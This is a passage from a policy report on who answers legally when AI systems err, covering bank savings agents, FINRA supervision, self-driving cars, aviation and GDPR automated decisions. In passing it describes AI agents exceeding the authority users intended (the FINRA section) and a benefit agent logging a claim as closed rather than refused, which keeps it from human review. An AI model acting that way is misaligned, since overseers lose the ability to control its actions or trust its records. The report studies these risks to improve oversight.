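Limits on the total amount transferred also matter, because an agent might make 200,000 small transfers in one afternoon, each acceptable on its own, that add up to an alarming sum. The Mills Review warned of correlated behaviour, in which systems built on similar models react in the same way at once. A limit on all transfers together might catch this where a limit on each customer's transfer wouldn't.

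Knight's failure to check the eighth server is also relevant to agents because suppliers update their models. A firm needs to know which version is running and to retest it after a change. Freshfields reports that the Review called for firms to move from checking a model at launch towards monitoring it in use.

Pre-trade limits work well because the most dangerous trading errors involve quantities: an order is too large, its price is absurd, or the firm owns too much. But if an agent handling a family's savings makes an ordinary transfer that is wrong because a bill is due on Thursday, no limit on size will catch the mistake.

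Kill switches are also less useful for agents than for trading algorithms. Stopping a trading algorithm leaves the firm with shares that it can usually sell, though perhaps at a loss. If a savings agent is due to move money back before a mortgage payment, switching it off could cause the payment to fail. The bank would need staff or simpler software to finish the agent's tasks.

Annual certification might help by making a senior person ask whether the controls exist. But a certificate signed in January provides little information about an agent that changes in March, and Knight's experience suggests that a chief executive can sign a carefully worded statement without learning much about the software.

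### FINRA's supervision rule

American brokers already have a general duty to supervise, which extends to their use of AI. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to supervise its staff through a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. Firms must assign staff to qualified supervisors and keep written procedures, and the firm has final responsibility for supervision.

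FINRA stated in a June 2024 regulatory notice that its rules are technologically neutral and continue to apply when firms use generative AI. If a firm uses AI to review its employees' emails, for instance, its procedures should cover the model's accuracy and reliability and how the firm manages the technology.

In its oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human approval, go beyond the authority their users meant to give them, and take so many steps that firms can't easily trace the outcome. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to keep a human in the loop, how to record the agent's actions, and how to restrict what it can do.

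These suggestions created no new requirements. FINRA also left open how Rule 3110, which is about supervising people, applies to an AI agent. American lawyers face the same question with their own rule on assistants. A firm could assign a supervisor to the agent as if it were a junior broker, or supervise the employees who set it up and use it. The second option fits Rule 3110's wording better, but the first might be safer when the agent does most of the work and the employees rarely look at it.

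### A bad transfer within the limits

Suppose a British bank offers an agent that moves customers' spare money into savings accounts. It makes 100,000 transfers a month, and a small team monitors it and can switch it off, so the humans are observers. The bank requires the agent to leave at least £500 in the current account, move no more than £2,000 at a time, and use only accounts in the customer's own name.

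One customer has £2,300. The agent moves £1,800 into an account that requires 90 days' notice for withdrawals. Two days later, the customer's mortgage lender tries to collect £1,150, and the payment fails because only £500 is left. The lender had brought the collection date forward, but the agent had relied on the old date. The customer gets a penalty fee and a missed payment on their credit record.

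The transfer was within all three limits. To act against the head of savings for failing to prevent a breach, the FCA would first have to show that the bank had broken a rule. A single mistake that the bank quickly corrected might not be enough. But the Consumer Duty, the FCA's main rule on the treatment of retail customers, requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, and changes to collection dates are foreseeable. If the same thing happened to several hundred customers, the bank would find it much harder to defend itself.

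The FCA would bear the legal burden of proof, but the head of savings would still need evidence of the steps they took. The hardest decision to justify would be letting the agent use the notice account without asking anyone. Freshfields describes a model in which firms automate routine actions that are easy to reverse and keep stronger human controls for actions with larger consequences. A transfer to an instant-access account can be undone in moments, but the transfer to the notice account tied up the money for three months. The head of savings would need to show that someone had considered this difference, and ideally that customers had to confirm transfers they couldn't reverse.

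The manager would also need test results from before the launch, including cases with irregular wages and changed payment dates. Monitoring after the launch matters just as much. Suppose that in January, 20 out of every 100,000 transfers led to a failed payment within three days, and by April the rate was 90. A manager who saw the rate rising in February, asked why and suspended transfers to notice accounts would have a good defence. A manager whose bank had never counted failed payments would be difficult to defend, even if the agent had done very well in its tests.

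Pointing to the monitoring team wouldn't be enough. Kirk and colleagues advise firms to record what the person in the loop is supposed to do, when they can intervene and how they escalate a problem. A few people can't read 100,000 transfers a month, so a general instruction to "monitor the agent" would mean very little. But they could watch the rate of failed payments, stop the agent when the rate passes a set level and call the manager. The bank should have rehearsed this, including what happens to transfers already under way.

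To explain the error, the bank would need records of which collection date the agent used, where that date came from and which version of the model was running. If an outside company built the agent, the manager should also have evidence that the bank tested the supplier's claims. The fine in the TSB case suggests that a supplier's assurances are a weak defence on their own.

It might still be unclear which manager should answer. If the technology department installed an update that made the agent ignore changed dates, the chief operating officer might be responsible instead of, or as well as, the head of savings. The bank can reduce this uncertainty by assigning responsibility for the agent, its updates and its limits in the managers' Statements of Responsibilities before launch. The FCA judges managers by what was reasonable at the time, so neither would be at fault merely because the transfer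 turned out badly.

The case would be different if the customer had brought their own agent from a technology company. That company might need the FCA's authorisation. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company whose agent moves money isn't exempt just because it calls itself a technology provider. The bank would have to recognise that it was dealing with an agent, find out what the customer had allowed it to do, and decide whether to accept its payment instructions. The Mills Review expected that firms unable to settle who pays for an outside agent's mistakes would ask a human to confirm each step. The customer would then have to approve every transfer, including the one to the notice account, and might not remember the mortgage payment either.

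## Driving and flying: when responsibility passes to the company behind the system

Britain's law on self-driving cars names a company in advance to answer for how a car drives, much as its financial rules name a senior manager. It will also protect the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but only if the government has approved the car to drive without supervision. Most cars that can steer themselves still need a driver to watch the road, and that driver remains responsible.

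### Driver assistance and automated driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (the system can drive wherever a person could). At Level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. The driver must supervise a Level 2 car at all times, watching for hazards and stepping in without waiting for a warning.

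Under certain conditions, a Level 3 system does all the driving, including monitoring for hazards, but a person has to be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 system also works only under set conditions, such as within one city, but it can bring the car to a safe stop without help, so nobody has to be ready to take over. Waymo's driverless taxis, the best-known example of Level 4, were providing over 500,000 rides a week in eleven American metropolitan areas by May, according to the UK government's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026).

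The difference between Levels 2 and 3 is mainly whether the maker designed the car to rely on a human supervisor, rather than how skilfully the car drives. A Level 2 car might change lanes, stop at traffic lights and go for hours without a mistake, and it remains at Level 2 even if the driver falls asleep.

Level 2 systems are called "driver assistance", although the driver of a car that chooses its own speed, lane and turns is supervising AI work. The term describes who is responsible better than who is driving. Brand names have often suggested the opposite. In November, Tesla renamed its Full Self-Driving system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, where it is seeking wider approval (Salisbury, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*).

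### The company that answers for an authorised car

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle that passes a "self-driving test". To pass, the vehicle must be capable of travelling autonomously, safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and that no person is monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately. A car that needs a driver to watch it therefore can't pass.

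A vehicle may pass the test in some places and conditions and fail it in others, so the authorisation has to specify where and when each self-driving feature may operate. Engineers call these limits the feature's operational design domain. The government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), gives a list of streets and "not in snow" as examples. The limits matter because good results in one city may not carry over to another. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that safety studies from American cities would hold on London's complex road network.

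Each authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", which will probably be its manufacturer or the developer of its driving software. This company has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. It must be of good repute, financially sound and competent, and it is listed on a public register. In the permit office, by contrast, an inquiry would have to work out afterwards how far the software supplier was responsible.

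Under the Act, a self-driving vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence if a person were in control. Nobody has to establish what the software intended, because the Act assumes that nothing can be proved about that imaginary person's state of mind. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that after an infraction, the government can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

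The Act does not make the infraction itself a crime by the company. Its main criminal offences for these companies are giving the government false safety information and withholding information they have to provide. Individuals convicted of either can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

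The government can require the company to nominate a person to be responsible for this information. If the company commits the offence, so does the nominated person, unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions. Unlike a senior manager in finance, the nominated person therefore bears the burden of proof. Other senior managers at the car company commit the offence only if they consented to or connived in it.

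A human driver who kills someone by running a red light may go to prison. If an authorised car does the same because of a software error that nobody hid, the company faces fines and the loss of its authorisation. Corporate manslaughter law might apply after a gross failure, but otherwise there may be no criminal conviction. A bereaved family could reasonably see this as a loss of accountability. But suspending an authorisation can take every car with the same fault off the road, which imprisoning one driver cannot do. The Act also provides for independent inspectors to investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame, as already happens with aircraft and trains.

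### When the driver's immunity begins and ends

The Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge" while an authorised feature of the relevant kind is driving. The user-in-charge must be in a position to control the vehicle but not be controlling it, and does not commit an offence arising from the way it is driven.

Suppose a driver switches on such a feature on a motorway and starts reading a book. The car detects roadworks ahead and issues a "transition demand", telling the driver to take control within ten seconds. The Act does not specify the number of seconds, but under a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, if the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting an emergency stop, except in urgent cases such as a severe fault.

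| Moment | Who answers for how the car drives |
|---|---|
| The driver is in control | The driver |
| The self-driving feature is on | The company |
| The car has demanded a takeover and the ten seconds are running | The company |
| The driver takes the wheel | The driver, except for the results of something the car had already done |
| The ten seconds end and the driver has not responded | The driver, unless the car fails to deal safely with the lack of response |

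The exception in the fourth row protects someone who takes over a car that is already heading for a collision. It stops applying if their own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver and contributes to the offence. In the last row, a car that slows down and stops has done what the rules require, so the driver could be prosecuted if stopping there is an offence. If the car carries on into the roadworks, the driver keeps the immunity.

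Anyone who may legally sit in the driving seat, including people with disabilities, must be able to perceive the demand to take control. The driver must have enough time to prepare and take over, and the car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime. When the time runs out, the car must alert the driver again.

The immunity covers only the way the car is driven. The law still treats the user-in-charge as the driver for other purposes, so being drunk or unlicensed remains an offence. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or parking offences if the user-in-charge walks away from the badly parked car. Someone who deliberately tampers with the equipment to use the feature outside its permitted area gets no immunity.

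A driver who relies on the immunity in court has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, in most cases, that the period for taking over had not ended. That would be difficult without data from the car. The UN regulation requires cars to record when the system was switched on or off and when it issued a takeover demand. The company may be the first to hold this data, and its interests may conflict with the driver's. The Act allows the government to make companies collect and share such information, but leaves the details to later regulations.

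### Cars with no one in the driving seat

Some authorised vehicles will travel without a user-in-charge. A second kind of company, a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator", must oversee each of these journeys. It has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems, such as a car breaking down or blocking an ambulance. One company can be both the self-driving entity and the operator.

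Using a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it will be a crime unless an authorised feature is driving and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. If the vehicle kills someone during this illegal use, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Passengers are not responsible for how the vehicle behaves.

A taxi or bus service also needs a permit, and the permit holder will eventually deal mainly with matters such as accessibility and the safeguarding of passengers. For a driverless taxi, the self-driving entity would then answer for a driving fault, the operator for a slow response to a breakdown, and the permit holder for leaving a wheelchair user at the kerb. Responsibility will be harder to divide if a software fault stops a car in a junction and it stays there because nobody at the operator notices.

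### What is in force

The government intends to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026) reports that the government can't authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, which will go before Parliament in 2027. Only an authorised vehicle can have a user-in-charge, so no driver in Britain can use the immunity yet.

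The draft principles require cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. They do not cover the return of control to a person, which the consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles*, leaves to other parts of the framework. The government asked for evidence on transition demands until March 2026 and is still developing the regulations. It is therefore not settled how long a driver will have to take over, which will determine when the driver can be prosecuted again.

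The permit scheme for passenger services started early, on 15 May 2026, to allow small pilots. The Vehicle Certification Agency assesses whether a vehicle can drive itself under the older Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. That law makes the insurer liable for an accident that a listed vehicle causes while driving itself. During the pilots, permit holders and their partners must handle software updates, maintenance and problems on the road.

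London's first robotaxi service began outside this scheme on 3 September, when Uber and the British company Wayve started carrying paying passengers in cars licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported that a licensed driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible for the whole journey. At that point no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London, where Transport for London must also consent.

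The person at the controls in British trials without passengers is in a similar position. Connick (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, told the London Assembly that the law requires a competent, licensed person who is ready, able and willing to take control. That person is as responsible as any other driver, even if the software does nearly all the driving. An American safety driver was convicted after a death in a trial of this kind.

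### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each change disrupted its prediction of her path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to prevent unnecessary emergency stops and to give the safety driver time to react. However, the car alerted the driver only after the delay, 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the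 Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its safety drivers poorly and done too little to keep them from becoming complacent. Months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two people to one. It could review video of its drivers but rarely did.

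In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

Vasquez's conviction is defensible, since watching the road was her job and an attentive driver might well have prevented the death. It is harder to explain why she was the only person convicted when the NTSB found serious failings throughout the company. Some researchers think the nearest human absorbed the blame. A prosecutor could show what Vasquez was doing in the last few seconds much more easily than prove that a particular manager's decision about crew sizes was criminal.

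### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a civil jury divided the fault between the driver and Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Level 2 Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

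McGee admitted that he was wrong to let his phone distract him, and he settled with the victims separately. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. Fortune (2025) reported that their lawyers also said even the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead.

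In August 2025 the jury found the driver, McGee, 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant's conduct. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, although the jury considered the driver twice as responsible. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

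Tesla asked for a new trial or a smaller award. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla planned to appeal to the regional federal appeals court. It argues that a pretrial agreement caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Particle.news' *Judge Upholds $243 Million Verdict Finding Tesla Partly Liable*. The cap would reduce the total to about $170 million. The plaintiffs dispute this interpretation.

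The two cases can't be used to compare directly how courts treat drivers and companies, because a criminal court must decide whether a defendant is guilty beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil jury can divide fault by percentages on weaker proof. But the Tesla jury could consider whether the system's design had encouraged the driver's inattention. Vasquez pleaded guilty, so there was no trial to examine that question.

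Neither driver would have had immunity under the British Act, because both cars needed someone to watch the road. The Act leaves the driver's responsibility at Level 2 unchanged but restricts how companies can advertise such cars. It reserves certain terms for authorised vehicles and prohibits marketing likely to confuse people about what a car can do. Those rules address the complaint about Autopilot's name, but drivers can still stop watching the road after the car has gone months without a mistake, whatever it is called.

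### The pilot in command

Responsibility for a flight does not pass to the autopilot's maker when the crew switches the system on, even though it can fly an airliner for most of a journey. US federal aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" on it. Under international rules, the pilot in command is responsible whether or not they are handling the controls. In an emergency, the pilot may depart from the flight rules as far as the situation requires.

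Pilots are better able to take on this responsibility than most drivers. They train on the type of aircraft they fly, airliners normally have a second pilot, and they often have minutes to respond to a problem at cruising altitude. Regulators also certify the aircraft and its equipment in advance, so the manufacturer answers to them for the design and the pilot is responsible for the flight.

But final authority is of little use if the pilot doesn't know what the automation can do. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a faulty reading. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals before the first crash. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its employees had deceived the regulator about the software, and it agreed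 to pay more than $2.5 billion. A judge dismissed the criminal case in 2025 at the government's request. The British Act makes it an offence to give false or incomplete safety information, which would cover similar conduct by a self-driving car company.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI in aviation into three levels. At Level 1, assistance, the system provides information or supports a decision, for instance by suggesting an airport to divert to. At Level 2, human-AI teaming, the system also acts. It may carry out tasks under the pilot's direction, or work with the pilot towards a shared goal and take some decisions under supervision. At Level 3, advanced automation, the system decides and acts with limited or no human oversight.

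Level 1 is AI-assisted work and Level 3 is not, but Level 2 includes both AI-assisted work and human-supervised AI work. A pilot who chooses the new route and has the system enter it still controls how the work is done. If the system chooses the route and changes course while the pilot monitors it, the pilot is supervising AI work. In both cases the pilot in command keeps final legal authority.

EASA's detailed guidance of March 2024 covered only Levels 1 and 2. In November 2025 the agency published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers how developers should test and document AI systems, how people work with them, and how to assess ethical risks. EASA planned a second proposal to apply this framework to particular fields of aviation. The levels help regulators decide what evidence to ask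 for. Unlike the British Act, which will transfer drivers' responsibility to a company, they do not transfer the pilot's.

### What an office agent lacks

The British transfer of responsibility can work because someone tests the car before the driver stops watching it. Reed and colleagues contrast this certification for a single activity with agentic AI, a general-purpose technology that customers adapt to many uses. The permit office's agent might be a general model with local instructions and access to the office's files. Even if a regulator had tested the model, it would not have tested it with those instructions and files. No public authority has compared the agent with a careful and competent environmental officer and then relieved the officer of responsibility for the agent's decisions.

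Such a test would also be harder to write. Traffic law already lists offences such as running a red light, but there is no equivalent list for poor judgement about a wastewater permit. An office could start with errors that are easy to define, such as granting a permit without samples from every season.

An office can give its agent an operating domain, such as renewals for small, unchanged sites, but it would have trouble enforcing this limit. A car can check its position against a map and detect heavy rain, but whether a site is "unchanged" may depend on a sentence in a neighbour's letter. An agent that misreads the letter will treat the case as within its limits.

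An agent should be able to hand a case back to an officer more easily than a car can hand control back to a driver on a motorway, because a permit application can wait until Monday without endangering anyone. But the agent has to detect that the case needs an officer, and in the factory's case it did not flag the winter samples. A Level 3 car can also miss a hazard and so fail to tell the driver to take over. The car's company answers for that failure, while the officer who clicked "approve" has already taken responsibility for the agent's decision.

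The office's record of approval also doesn't show whether the agent sent the officer a particular question to settle or a finished draft. The office could record each question the agent sent to a person, the documents it supplied and the answer it received. It could also require the agent to leave a permit undecided if nobody replied. These changes would clarify what the officer had decided. The supplier would still have to accept responsibility for the rest, and the officer would need a rule like the driver's immunity to be released from that responsibility.

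## Government decisions about individuals: when human involvement counts

When a public body makes a decision about a person, such as whether they get a benefit or a visa, European data protection law gives that person rights that depend on whether a human took a real part in the decision. If an official only signed what a machine decided, the law may treat the decision as the machine's. The public body, rather than the official, then has to show that it was allowed to let a machine decide.

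### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's housing benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR includes the automatic refusal of an online credit application among its examples of decisions it covers.

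An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Public bodies mostly need an authorising law, because they rarely decide under a contract and people can't freely consent when the authority asking controls their income.

A decision falls outside Article 22 if even one official weighs the case and could decide differently. This gives an agency a reason to put a person at the end of the process, even if that person does nothing. Suppose software proposes to stop 300 people's housing benefit, and an official selects the whole list and clicks "confirm". If the click counted as human involvement, those 300 people would lose protections they would have had if the software had acted alone.

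Regulators have resisted that result for years. In 2019, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

### The SCHUFA judgment

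SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. A lender turned down a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

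OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden after the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. That court asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. No one disputed that SCHUFA, the credit agency, produced the score automatically. The score also significantly affected OQ, the loan applicant, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

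The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. SCHUFA would not have to provide this, because it would not have made a decision, and the bank generally couldn't, because it didn't have the information.

The court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception covered it, and the Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that the German statute on credit scores provided a valid one.

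### An official who follows a score

Suppose a contractor gives every housing benefit claim a fraud score, and an official decides whether to suspend payments. The official suspends payments on 98 of 100 claims with high scores. On the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score may itself be the decision, even though the official signs each suspension. The contractor would then need a law that authorises its scoring, and would have to explain the logic to claimants.

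As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders responded to low scores. The CJEU did not examine how carefully anyone at the bank had considered OQ's application. An agency can't easily get round this approach by adding a token reviewer, but a score could also count as the decision when the reviewer is careful. An official who opened all 100 files and found 98 overwhelming cases would have the same record as one who opened none.

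The agency could test how much the score influences officials by having them decide a batch of high-scoring claims without seeing the scores. If they still suspended about 98 in 100, the score would be making little difference. If they suspended only 60, it would be determining the outcome for many claimants.

The judgment is harder to apply when a single agency both calculates the score and makes the final decision. The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection when three parties are involved, but an agency that built its own software should be able to explain it. A court could then just ask whether the official's decision rested solely on automated processing, which depends on what the official did.

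### The UK's replacement test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour). These provisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

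The new law is more permissive than the old one. An organisation may now take most significant decisions without a human, as long as it tells the person about the decision, lets them make representations, provides human intervention and lets them contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

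These safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so a claimant whose case an official has really considered does not get them. Even then, LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in the public sector, notes that wider data protection law and the rules for public bodies will often still require review and transparency.

The Act also lets ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, that certain kinds of human involvement do or do not count as meaningful. A future government could use this power to rule out bulk approvals or to declare that a quick approval is enough.

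The same section of the Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. A "reject" button that nobody presses would therefore be enough human involvement for an intelligence service, but it would not count as meaningful involvement in a benefits office.

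### What a reviewer needs

The regulator's latest detailed guidance on the new test is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft on automated decision-making (ADM) published on 31 March. The draft says the reviewer must have the authority and discretion to change the outcome. In its 2019 advice, the ICO also said reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. An official whose manager expects 95 percent agreement with the system has formal authority to change the outcome but cannot freely use it.

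Reviewers also have to consider the data and factors behind the decision, which an official who sees only a score can't do. They should have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.

Under the ICO's draft, the review must happen before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. The ICO doesn't suggest how many minutes a case needs or how many cases one person can handle.

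The ICO's research on recruitment, *Meaningful human involvement*, suggests that workload matters a great deal. Most employers believed that their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates themselves. The evidence indicated that they were in practice using it to make solely automated decisions. In one case study, the software rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review everyone but concentrated on the greens and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classed those rejections as solely automated.

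So one recruitment round can contain both decisions that involve a human and decisions that don't, and no human considers the people who do badly. A benefits office that sorts claims by score could easily end up doing the same.

Under the draft guidance, occasional spot checks aren't enough human involvement, because nobody looks at the other cases. By that standard, most renewals in the last phase of Utah's prescribing pilot would be solely automated decisions. The guidance also doesn't count designing the system or typing in the data as involvement in a decision.

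Organisations should also record how the human was involved, which requires more than a log of approvals. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared the contract terms for AI coding tools with the tools' documentation. The terms made users responsible for checking the output, but the paper found no record in the documentation that would show a user had done so. A benefits office could record the official's own reason for agreeing with the AI, at least in difficult cases.

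The guidance was still not final in November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described the regulator's products on automated decisions as forthcoming. The guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). ICO official Richard Nevinson has already said of AI agents that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, 2026).

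### A letter that was not a decision

European and British law give people extra protection when no human has judged their case. In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer lost a favourable result because no human had judged his.

Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office a large sum and had asked it to waive the interest. In December 2014 an officer entered some details into a computer system that produced letters from a template. The letter said Pintarich could settle the debt by paying about A$839,000, including interest, by the end of January. The officer did not check the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid on time, but the tax office later said it had never agreed to waive the interest.

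The Federal Court sided with the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision normally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter expressed a conclusion, but no officer had reached one about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt because government departments were already using automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He thought an authority should not be able to disown an official letter because of what an officer had or hadn't thought.

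The majority considered the facts unusual, and its approach makes some sense for a clerical slip. It is much harder to defend if an agency installs software so that no officer has to think about each case. The agency could then abandon any letter it regretted, and the recipient could not tell whether an officer had considered the case. The same reasoning could hurt someone who wants to appeal against a refusal, because there might be no decision to challenge. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the responsible official's own.

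The ICO defines a decision more broadly, as a conclusion or outcome that follows consideration or analysis, and a machine can do the analysis. Even this definition might not cover Pintarich's letter, since the template software didn't evaluate anything about him. But it would cover an AI agent that assessed a taxpayer's file and offered to waive the interest.

An official who clicks "approve" on an AI agent's draft has probably reached a conclusion in the Australian sense, however little of the file they read. That approval could therefore produce a valid decision in Australia but fail the British test for meaningful involvement.

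### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems themselves and divides the human oversight of high-risk ones between provider and deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must supply the means to understand, override and stop the system, and an interface that lets people oversee it effectively while it is running. If the provider can't build a safeguard into the product, it can specify one for the deployer to put in place.

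Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Article 26 also requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. The Act sets no maximum caseload, although "support" should arguably include enough time to do the job. If a provider builds a good override function but a benefits office gives each official 200 cases a day, the office is responsible for the failure of oversight.

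The Act is more specific about biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a list of suspects. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an information site, calls this the Act's strictest oversight requirement and the only one that sets a number of people. Some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt, though a false match can do the most damage there.

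These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late:

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment and policing | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
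| Systems already on the market when the duties start | Only if their design changes significantly |
| Such older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without a design change |

A government agency that starts using a benefits system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the oversight duties apply, unless its design changes significantly. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

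Some government software may never come under Articles 14 and 26. The preamble to the 2026 amendments gives tools that score applications for public permits and licences as an example of AI that is not high-risk but can still be biased. The GDPR could protect a person applying for such a licence more than the AI Act does.

### When an agent takes many small steps

Both laws work best when there is a recognisable moment of decision. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents often act without one. An agent takes many small actions that may each seem trivial but can add up to serious harm. Having a person approve each action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, but someone who reviews only overall patterns may notice the harm too late.

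Suppose an AI agent handles a housing benefit claim. It flags the proof of income as incomplete, sends a request for another document to the claimant's old address, and closes the claim when nobody replies within 28 days. The claimant loses the benefit, but an official asked to approve only refusals would never see the case, because the agent recorded it as closed rather than refused.

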